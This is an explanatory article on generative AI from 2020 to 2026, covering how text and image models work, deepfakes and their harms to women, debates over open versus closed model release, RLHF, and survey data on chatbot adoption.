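# Generative AI in the 2020s: how tools for making text, images and video spread, and what they have done to information, creative work and consent

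## What the tools are, and what was feared before 2021

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images, sound or video. It uses a generative model, a program that has learned patterns from many examples and produces new material like them. These examples, called training data, are web pages for a model that writes and photographs for one that makes pictures. Users steer the model with a prompt, an instruction or opening passage in ordinary language, such as "write a polite complaint about a late parcel". In 2020 most of these programs were still research demonstrations. By late 2026 they were everyday tools, but some of the fiercest arguments about them, over propaganda and faked video, began before most people could try one.

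AI-generated media is anything that a generative model has made or substantially rewritten, whether or not it is meant to deceive. A deepfake is AI-generated media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Some researchers define deepfakes differently, so counts of them depend a good deal on the definition used. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort 826 academic papers and found a stated or implied definition in 659 of them. Putting one person's identity onto another and an intent to deceive each appeared in about 95% of those definitions. About 6% also counted wholly invented people.

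### How a language model writes

A language model is a generative model for text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, which is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. After "She poured the tea into a", the model might give "cup" a probability of 60%, "mug" 20% and "bowl" 5%, with the remaining 15% spread over thousands of other pieces. The program then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If it picks "cup", the next piece might be "and" with a probability of 30% or a full stop with 25%. The chance of getting "cup and" is therefore 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Because of the random draws, the same prompt can give a different answer each time.

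Training repeats this exercise on text that people have written. The model predicts the next piece, and the software compares the prediction with the actual next piece. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the right piece would have scored a little higher. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model trained this way on 8 million web pages. The company chose pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up, as a rough filter for quality. Training does not check whether a sentence is true, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

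### Adversarial networks and the first deepfakes

For pictures, an important advance of the 2010s was the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two models against each other. A generator turns random numbers into a picture. A discriminator receives a picture, either a real one from the training data or one of the generator's, and estimates the probability that it is real. The paper likens them to counterfeiters and police, each forcing the other to improve. Both models compete over one quantity:

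V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real picture, z is the random numbers, G(z) is the picture the generator makes from them, D is the discriminator's estimate, and E means an average over many examples. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it. Against any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives each picture the value p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data is how likely the picture is among real data and p_g how likely it is among the generator's output. Once the two match, that value is one half for every picture and the discriminator can only guess. Practice is messier. A generator that trains too far ahead of its discriminator can get stuck making the same few pictures. (Diffusion models, which remove noise from random static in small steps, later took over much of this work.)

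Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019), in *The State of Deepfakes*, trace the word deepfake to a Reddit user of that name, who opened a forum on 2 November 2017 for swapping the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Reddit removed the forum on 7 February 2018. The face-swapping code remained on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and other people built programs that were easier to use. A *New York Times* reporter used one of them to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body, as Chesney and Citron recount in *Deep Fakes* (2019). He needed 1,861 images of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, and the result was only semi-realistic.

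DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, required far less effort. It went on sale on 23 June 2019, took 30 seconds per picture, and did not work on men. Four days later a journalist's critical article brought so much traffic that the site went down, and the app's makers withdrew it. Copies kept circulating, and two new services were soon selling what they called an improved version.

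### The fear of faked evidence

Chesney and Citron, two American law professors, used "deep fake" for any highly realistic digital falsification of images, video or audio. They imagined a video released the day before an election in which a candidate seems to say something inflammatory, and fake audio of a health official ordering the cover-up of an Ebola outbreak. They argued that the ability to make such fakes would spread quickly, because it depends on knowledge rather than scarce materials, and that social media would then carry the fakes far, because people pass on what is new and alarming. For the second claim, they cited a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter, in which false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than accurate ones. They concluded that well-timed fakes were bound to tip an election eventually.

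The evidence on spread concerned ordinary rumours, so while it supports the fear of realistic fakes, it also suggests that falsehoods can spread without them. Chesney and Citron's own opening example was a poor-quality fake. It was a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, altered to show her tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed it. In May 2019 someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, so that she seemed to slur her words. On one Facebook page it drew more than 2.2 million views in two days. If crude edits can already spread and deceive like this, a lack of realism may not be what limits deception, and better tools might add less to the problem than Chesney and Citron expected.

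Chesney and Citron also described a harm that doesn't require a fake. Once the public knows that software can forge convincing video, a person caught on a genuine recording can call it a deepfake and hope to be believed. They named this advantage the liar's dividend and pointed out that it grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. Warnings that help people doubt forgeries also make it easier to doubt real recordings.

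Ajder and colleagues had advised on two political cases that came close to this pattern. In Gabon, President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for months when the government released a video of his New Year's address. He looked odd in it, and opponents called it a deepfake. A week later soldiers attempted a coup and cited the video as proof that something was wrong with him. Forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation, and the government said that Bongo had suffered a stroke. In Malaysia, a sex tape allegedly showed a cabinet minister with a rival's aide. The aide said it was real, while the minister and the prime minister called it a deepfake. Experts found no sign of manipulation in that video either. Neither case is a clear example of the liar's dividend, because in Gabon the people calling the video fake were the accusers and had no wrongdoing of their own to hide, and in Malaysia the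 failure to find tampering does not prove the tape genuine. But both show that suspicion of deepfakes was already a political force in 2019.

In June and July 2019, Ajder and colleagues at Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed detection technology, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. The total had been 7,964 the previous December. Nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of the videos, and mainstream pornography sites held another 802. Every subject the team identified on the five largest dedicated sites they analysed was a woman. On YouTube, where the deepfakes were not pornographic, 61% of the subjects were men and 12% were politicians.

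The team searched sites and channels that specialised in deepfakes, and searched elsewhere for the keyword "deepfake". Someone passing off a political forgery as real would not label it a deepfake, so the 96% describes what people were making openly. The count also missed anything shared in private. The finding that 99% of the women worked in entertainment is partly a result of the method, because the team looked up names in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people. Even so, the count is decent evidence that the harm already under way in 2019 fell on women whose faces others had used without consent, while the election-eve video was still a prediction.

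### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the fear of cheap propaganda

The worry about text tools was that they would produce harmful writing in large volumes. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it warned that the model could be used to generate misleading news articles, impersonate people, produce abusive or faked social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It therefore withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters and published a much smaller one.

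OpenAI then released the model in stages, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes from inside the company. OpenAI published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, it watched what people did with the smaller model before deciding on the next. According to *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), researchers in language processing reacted largely negatively, and some claimed that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back for publicity. OpenAI admitted from the start that secrecy would not last long, because other researchers could rebuild the model. One group of students published a similar one partly to prove this.

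The feared wave of misuse did not appear, at least in public. OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found talk of misusing GPT-2, which had declined by May, but no working attempts. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The monitoring could easily have missed governments and skilled criminal groups, which do not discuss their plans on public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues knew of several governments that had experimented with language models.

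GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), members of the US public read short news articles and judged whether a person or a model had written each one. They were right 86% of the time about a deliberately bad model and 52% of the time about GPT-3, where guessing gives 50%. The GPT-3 figure was also 52% for articles of about 500 words. In a separate experiment, reported in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), evaluators correctly told human text from GPT-2's 57.9% of the time and from GPT-3's 49.9% of the time. They labelled about two thirds of the texts in the GPT-3 test as human, when only half were.

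So readers could no longer rely on their own judgement, and OpenAI estimated that the energy needed to generate 100 pages of text with GPT-3 cost only a few cents. Yet its researchers found no successful misuse by low- or mid-skilled groups, and professional threat analysts saw no change in the operations of advanced ones. The researchers attributed this to the model's unreliability. If a propaganda bot writes nonsense one time in a hundred, somebody has to read everything before it goes out, and that person's time limits the scale of the operation. The researchers expected later models to remove this limit.

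### Measuring how much is machine-made

If readers cannot recognize AI-generated items, counting them requires a detector, software that estimates whether AI made a given item. OpenAI built one for GPT-2 in 2019 with a detection rate of about 95%, and judged it not accurate enough to use alone. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-generated items that it catches, and its specificity is the share of human-made items that it correctly passes. Specificity matters more when AI-generated items are rare, because even a small error rate then wrongly flags many human-made items.

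A detector with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity catches 80% of machine-made web pages and wrongly flags 2% of other pages.

| Machine-made pages in 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| 10 | 8 | about 20 | about 28 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

When 100 of the pages are machine-made, the number the detector flags is nearly right, but only because its 20 misses and 18 false alarms almost cancel out. When 10 are machine-made, it flags nearly three times that number, and about seven in ten of the flagged pages are human work. When none are machine-made, it still flags 20 pages.

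Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct for them. Call the true share p and the flagged share q. The flagged pages are the machine-made ones that the detector catches plus the human ones that it wrongly flags:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first row of the table, this is (0.098 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.078 / 0.78, or 10%. For the second row, it is 0.0078 / 0.78, or 1%. Both results match the true values.

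The formula comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a group of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%, the corrected figure is 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

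Studies of AI text run the same risk. If a detector flags 2.8% of pages, the estimated share that is machine-made is about 1% at a specificity of 98% and 2.3% at 99%, so a difference of one percentage point more than doubles the estimate. The formula gives no result when a detector flags human and machine-made pages at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero. It can also return a negative share, a sign that the assumed error rates do not fit the data.

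One way to estimate a detector's specificity is to run it on web pages from before 2022. Almost none of those pages came from a language model, so nearly every flag is a false alarm. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses archived pages in this way, and its uncorrected counts for those years are well above the corrected ones. It also estimates error rates separately for different kinds of page, because a detector that does well on one kind can fail on another. One detector in the study caught only about 15% of the machine-made text in a benchmark of languages other than English.

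## 2021 to 2022: image and text generators reach the public

At the start of 2021, OpenAI had a program that drew pictures from captions, but the public could only look at a page of samples. By the end of 2022 anyone could use several such programs, one of which ran on home computers, and ChatGPT was answering questions typed in ordinary language. The main technical changes were the diffusion model for pictures and, for text, a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers.

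### From a caption to a picture

A text-to-image model has to connect words with pictures, which it learns to do from captioned images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches captions to images and was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The researchers looked for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, most of them from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase.

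CLIP has a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an image encoder, which does the same for a picture. During training, the software compares every caption with every image in each batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs, which makes more than a billion combinations. It then adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs get different ones. The team had first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was much less efficient because people describe similar pictures so differently. After training, the words "a dog in the snow" and a photograph of a dog in the snow have similar embeddings, and an image generator can use such an embedding as its description of what to draw.

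The picture itself comes from a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from spoiled images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that this method could produce high-quality pictures, though their model did not take prompts. Training starts with a real picture x and some random static n of the same size. The software picks a step t between 1 and 1,000 at random and mixes the two:

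x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · n

The number a_t shrinks as t grows. With Ho and colleagues' settings, at step 250 the picture has a weight of 0.72 and the static 0.69, so they are about equally strong. By step 500, the picture's weight is 0.28 and the static's is 0.96. At step 1,000, the picture's weight is below 0.01, and a viewer would see only static.

The network receives the mixture and the step number, and estimates the static. In a text-to-image model it also receives c, the embedding of the caption. If f is the network, training tries to make this quantity small:

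L = E[ |n − f(x_t, t, c)|² ]

This is the squared difference between the static that the software added and the network's estimate of it, averaged over many pictures, steps and random samples of static. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the estimate covers all the static in the mixture, not only the static from the latest step. The caption helps because a red smudge is easier to interpret if the caption mentions a bus.

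To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static. The network estimates the static in the image, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate (about 2% at the first step). It then adds a little fresh static and repeats the process. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. The overall layout appears first and the fine detail last. Different starting static leads to a different picture, even with the same prompt.

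A network trained like this may follow the prompt only loosely. *Classifier-free guidance*, the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), corrects for that. The software leaves the caption blank for some of the training, so that one network learns to remove noise both with and without a prompt. When generating, the network makes both estimates at every step, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the formula, which in plain symbols is

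estimate = f(blank) + s × (f(prompt) − f(blank))

At s = 1 this is just the estimate with the prompt, and a larger s pushes the picture harder towards the prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that setting s to 1.5 improved its text-to-image model's FID score from 23.3 to 12.6. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

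### Why it could run on a home graphics card

Early diffusion models needed a lot of computing power because the network had to process every pixel at every step. According to Rombach and colleagues, training the most powerful ones took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single graphics processor, and generating 50,000 images took about five days on a newer processor. Yet most of the data in a digital picture describes detail too fine for people to notice.

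Their answer, latent diffusion, first trains an encoder that compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers and a decoder that turns the grid back into nearly the same picture. The diffusion model then works only on the grid. Its training loss is the one above, with the compressed picture in place of x. During generation, the decoder runs once, at the end. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a 512-by-512-pixel picture becomes a 64-by-64 grid, with one sixty-fourth as many positions to process.

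Compression factors between 4 and 16 worked best when the team trained models with different factors on the same hardware. Models with little or no compression learned slowly, and a factor of 32 threw away too much detail. In a test of filling in missing parts of photographs, the compressed models were at least 2.7 times as fast as the one that worked on pixels. They still lose some fine detail, which matters for uses that need precision.

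Stable Diffusion, the best-known model built on this work, needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card and made a 512-by-512-pixel image in a few seconds, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The company trained it for about a month on a cluster of 4,000 specialist processors, which was far beyond a hobbyist's means. Most people who could run such a model could not have trained one, so their access depended on whether its makers published it.

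### LAION: billions of captions from the web

Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. A group called LAION built it with almost no human checking, as Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B*. LAION had already released a set of 400 million pairs, while the largest public collection in English from anyone else had about 100 million.

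The team started from Common Crawl, a public archive that has been copying web pages since 2008, and looked for images with alt-text, a description that screen-reading software can read aloud to people who cannot see the picture. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the images. The team discarded images under 5 kilobytes and captions under five characters, then used CLIP to compare each image with its caption. They removed English pairs with a similarity score below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This cut 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion, of which 2.32 billion had English captions.

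The dataset contains image links and captions but not the images, so anyone training on it has to download them. Some captions are poor because website owners also fill alt-text with keywords to attract search engines. CLIP was used to choose which pairs to keep, so its errors carry over too. A classifier marked 3% of the images as pornographic or sexualised. The team tagged these but left them in for researchers to study, and warned that automatic filters would miss some harmful material. Stability AI trained on a subset that another model had selected for beauty, based on ratings from early testers.

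Schuhmann and colleagues "strongly recommend" using the LAION-5B dataset only for academic research in its current form. By the time their paper came out in October 2022, Stability AI, which funded LAION, had already released Stable Diffusion, a model trained on the dataset, under a licence that allowed commercial use. Within a week of the release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022). He was delighted by the model but pointed out that the artists whose pictures it was trained on had not consented, and that it could threaten their living. That complaint soon reached the courts.

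### From waiting lists to open release

OpenAI announced the first DALL·E on 5 January 2021 but did not let the public try it. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) describes the model as a version of GPT-3 with 12 billion parameters, rather than a diffusion model. It treats a picture as a sequence of 1,024 pieces, chosen from a set of 8,192, and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. OpenAI trained it on 250 million image-text pairs, according to *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021). For each caption on the announcement page, the model made 512 pictures and CLIP picked the best 32, so the samples looked better than its typical output. Rewording a caption could make the model fail.

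OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2, which used diffusion, in April 2022. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes how it worked in two stages. One model predicted the CLIP embedding of a matching image from the caption, and a diffusion model turned that embedding into a picture. OpenAI first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. On 18 May it started to admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list, and it asked them not to share realistic pictures of faces (Jang, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, 2022). On 20 July it began inviting a million more. It gave users the right to sell their pictures and charged $15 for 115 prompts beyond a free monthly allowance (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). The service refused to draw public figures or accept uploaded photographs with realistic faces, and banned violent, sexual and political images. OpenAI ended the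 waiting list on 28 September, when it reported 1.5 million users (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available without waitlist*, 2022).

Midjourney, a smaller company, moved faster. It opened to everyone for a 24-hour trial in July, as Vice's *Inside Midjourney, the Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* reported, and began an open beta later that month. People used it through Discord, a chat service, by typing a command followed by a description. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney*, users got 25 free prompts, then paid $10 a month for 200 or $30 for unlimited prompts. Pictures went into a public gallery unless the customer paid for a corporate plan.

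Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022, after a short stage in which only researchers could use it. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, which means its makers published the numbers it learned in training, in this case a file of about 4 gigabytes. Anyone can run and alter the model without their permission. DALL·E's users could not do this, because DALL·E ran only on OpenAI's computers. Within a week of Stable Diffusion's release, Willison found people turning crude sketches into detailed paintings, building a Photoshop add-on and converting a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* into 3D-style animation frame by frame.

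### The dispute over open release

Supporters of open release argued that it spreads the benefits and lets outsiders look for faults. Schuhmann and colleagues complained that large datasets and models were concentrated in a few industrial laboratories, where independent researchers could not trace the causes of bad behaviour. They had some evidence that openness helps. After LAION published its earlier set of 400 million pairs, outside researchers documented misogynistic and pornographic material in it, and LAION added better tagging to the larger set. About a week after Stable Diffusion's release, Willison and Andy Baio, a fellow technology writer, were examining 12 million of its training images, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for DALL·E 2.

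ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported critics' concern that Stable Diffusion lacked DALL·E 2's filters against images of public figures and toxic content. The public version came with a safety filter, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* told users that they could readily adjust it. The licence forbade illegal uses and false information, but the company could not see what people generated at home. Rombach and colleagues, whose method made the model possible, had warned in 2021 that cheaper image generation would make deepfakes easier to produce, and that deepfakes disproportionately affect women.

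A company that runs its model on its own computers can refuse a prompt, close an account or tighten a filter after something goes wrong. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that others hold. Withdrawing the model file does not stop those copies from circulating, just as copies of the DeepNude app kept circulating after its makers withdrew it in 2019.

The critics are right that open release is irreversible, and the best evidence for the value of outside scrutiny doesn't fully answer them. Researchers found faults in LAION, a dataset that its makers could have published without anyone releasing a finished model. Releasing a model's weights does let researchers run further tests, such as checking how it behaves with its filters off, but it also lets people who want to misuse the model turn those filters off.

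Closed release had its own weaknesses. In May 2022 Jang reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared DALL·E 2 images as possible violations, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those. That is fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 images, but it excludes any the systems missed, and the users were a selected group. OpenAI acknowledged in its risk document, quoted in the AI Incident Database, that even a limited preview could encourage others to invest in similar technology. OpenAI used a waiting list to control who could use DALL·E 2, but only four months after the preview began, Stability AI launched a comparable tool without those controls and credited insights from DALL·E 2 in its announcement.

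### The prize at the Colorado State Fair

In August 2022 the Colorado State Fair awarded the $300 first prize in its digital art contest to *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which Jason Allen had made with Midjourney. When Allen announced the win online, many artists were furious and accused him of what amounted to cheating, as Roose (2022) reported in *AI Generated Art Won a Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*. Allen replied that he had won and "didn't break any rules".

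Allen spent over 80 hours refining his prompts and made 900 images in the process, according to Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition*. He then enlarged the chosen picture with another AI program and had it printed on canvas. AI Business' *Art Generated by AI Wins First Prize at Colorado State Fair* adds that he refined "at least 10%" of the picture in Photoshop and that he entered to make a statement.

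Part of the dispute was over whether Allen had been honest about using AI. Allen said he had told fair officials that he used Midjourney, as Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair* reported, but the judges said they learned of it only afterwards. Even if he wrote "Midjourney" on the form, a judge in August 2022 might well not have known what it was. The next year, the fair introduced a rule requiring entrants to disclose any use of AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*.

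Disclosure doesn't settle whether the picture was Allen's art. He spent hours choosing and rejecting images, much as a photographer takes hundreds of shots to get one, and the category already included digitally manipulated photographs. Unlike a photographer, though, he relied on a model trained on other artists' pictures, and he did not decide most of what is on the canvas, such as the exact folds of a dress. One of the two judges, Dagny McKinley, told Hyperallergic that the story in the picture was among the first things that drew her to it. Her reaction shows that the image could affect a viewer as art does, but not how much credit Allen deserves for it.

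### Teaching a language model to answer

GPT-3 could write fluent text in 2020, but it was awkward to use. It had learned to continue web pages, where the text after a question is not always an answer. Someone who typed "What should I ask at a job interview?" might get five more questions, as if from a list. Skilled users avoided this by including several worked examples in the prompt, so that the most likely continuation was the answer they wanted.

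OpenAI's solution was to train the model further on what people asked for and which answers they preferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This is instruction tuning.
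2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer.
3. The language model answered another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and the software adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

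The last two steps are known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the resulting model, InstructGPT, and GPT-3 both had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Some of the improvement therefore came from making careful prompts unnecessary, which helps beginners most. The contractors even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size, to the full GPT-3.

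Although people preferred its answers, InstructGPT still made up facts and accepted questions with false premises. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it added invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the training reflected the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, but they judged mainly English prompts from people who already used OpenAI's tools.

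On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained on conversations in much the same way. Anyone who signed up could use it for free on a web page, ask follow-up questions or tell it to try again. OpenAI kept the weights private, as it had with GPT-3 and DALL·E 2.

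## 2022 to 2026: how many people use the tools, and for what

ChatGPT had more than a million registered users within five days of its release. OpenAI counted more than 100 million weekly users after one year, almost 350 million after two, and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. The company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026). It announced at the end of July 2026 that it had passed 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By early December 2026 it reported over 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg).

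These are counts of accounts and devices, so the number of people is somewhat lower. Someone with two email addresses can count twice, as Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge, and so can someone who uses ChatGPT while logged out on both a phone and a laptop in the same week. Companies also count over different periods. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October 2026 that its Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure is monthly and rose by 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). It includes people who opened the app just once in the month, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's weekly figure.

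### Surveys of American adults

The most detailed independent figures come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in August 2024, and that 24% used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in 2026.

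Pew used to ask whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, but in 2026 it asked whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up would say yes to the old question and probably no to the new one, so Pew's figures may slightly understate the growth.

Use varies a great deal with age, as the tables in Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) show:

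| Share of US adults, February 2026 | All | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot at all | 49% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use one daily | 24% | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| To search for information | 42% | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| For tasks at work (employed adults only) | 38% | 41% | 43% | 29% | 18% |
| To create or edit images or video | 24% | 34% | 34% | 18% | 5% |
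| To get news | 13% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 8% |

People in their thirties and forties are now almost as likely to use generative AI tools as people under 30. In 2024, 41% of the older group used them, compared with 55% of the younger group. A quarter of American adults now use image tools, which hardly anyone outside the field could use at the start of 2022.

Few people go to a chatbot for news, but many read machine-written text elsewhere. In the same survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries above search results, a larger share than use chatbots for any purpose. Another 10% weren't sure whether they read them.

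Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, 54% named worries about their personal information and 45% named distrust of the answers. Only 29% said that not knowing how to use a chatbot was a major reason. About two thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

Most of the ChatGPT users that OpenAI counts live in countries that American surveys do not cover. Pew's figure of 44% of US adults amounts to a little under 120 million people, while OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in the same month. Even if all of those Americans used ChatGPT every week, they would make up only about an eighth of OpenAI's count. The surveys neither confirm nor contradict that global total.

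### At work

Gallup, another polling company, asks US employees how often they use AI in their jobs. The share who use it at least a few times a year rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in early 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). In the early 2026 survey of 23,717 employees, only 28% used AI at least a few times a week and 13% used it daily, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026). By August the three shares had risen to 53%, 32% and 16%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

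But daily use was only 4% in 2023, according to Tech.co's *Poll*, and has since quadrupled, while the headline figure has risen two and a half times. Daily use is most common in technology, where 44% of employees used AI every day in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other industries that Gallup tracks.

### Why the surveys disagree

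Published figures for American use range from about a quarter of adults to nearly two thirds, mostly because surveys ask different questions. Within the Pew survey alone, 24% of adults reported using chatbots daily, while 51% said they "interact with artificial intelligence" at least once a day. When Pew asked the broader question in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 41% already said daily, and they can't have meant chatbots. People may also take "AI" to mean a voice assistant or a list of recommended films, so a survey that uses the term without examples will count some of those uses.

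Surveys also differ in whether they ask about a person or a household. In June 2025 the US Census Bureau asked whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months, and 57% of adults said yes, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The article's first paragraph gives this as the share of Americans who have used AI, which is a different claim. If every household had two adults, each with an independent 35% chance of being a user, 58% of households would have at least one user (1 − 0.65²). People who live together tend to share habits, so the real gap between individual and household use is probably smaller. The household question may also explain why 40- to 54-year-olds, many of whom live with teenagers, reported the most use in the Census survey, while Pew found the most among the under-30s.

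Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* puts the share of people familiar with AI tools who say they use them "often" at 24%, up from 17% the previous autumn. The figure's similarity to Pew's for daily use is a coincidence, because the two surveys covered different populations.

Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults the polling company surveyed around the start of 2026 had used AI tools in the past month. The figure was still 60% for asking a chatbot a question, well above the 49% in Pew's poll who use a chatbot at all, so wording doesn't explain all of the difference. The two polls may have reached different people. Pew recruits its panel at random by post, but only about 3% of those it first selects end up answering, and every pollster has to correct for the people who don't. The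 two polls' figures for daily use are close, at 26% and 24%, which makes daily use the most reliable of these measures.

### What people ask for

Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT conversations directly instead of using surveys, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages by topic so that no researcher read them. The sample leaves out business accounts and anyone who gave an age under 18, wasn't logged in, or had refused to let OpenAI train on their chats.

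Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. Requests for information rose from 14% to 24%, and practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, stayed at about 29%. The "multimedia" category grew from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released a new image generator. This category also includes analysing and finding pictures, so image generation accounts for less than the full 7%.

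Writing's share of ChatGPT messages fell, but the number of writing requests rose because total use grew so quickly. Users sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day a year later. Applying the shares to those totals gives roughly 160 million writing requests a day at the start and 630 million at the end. Multimedia requests rose from about 9 million to more than 180 million a day.

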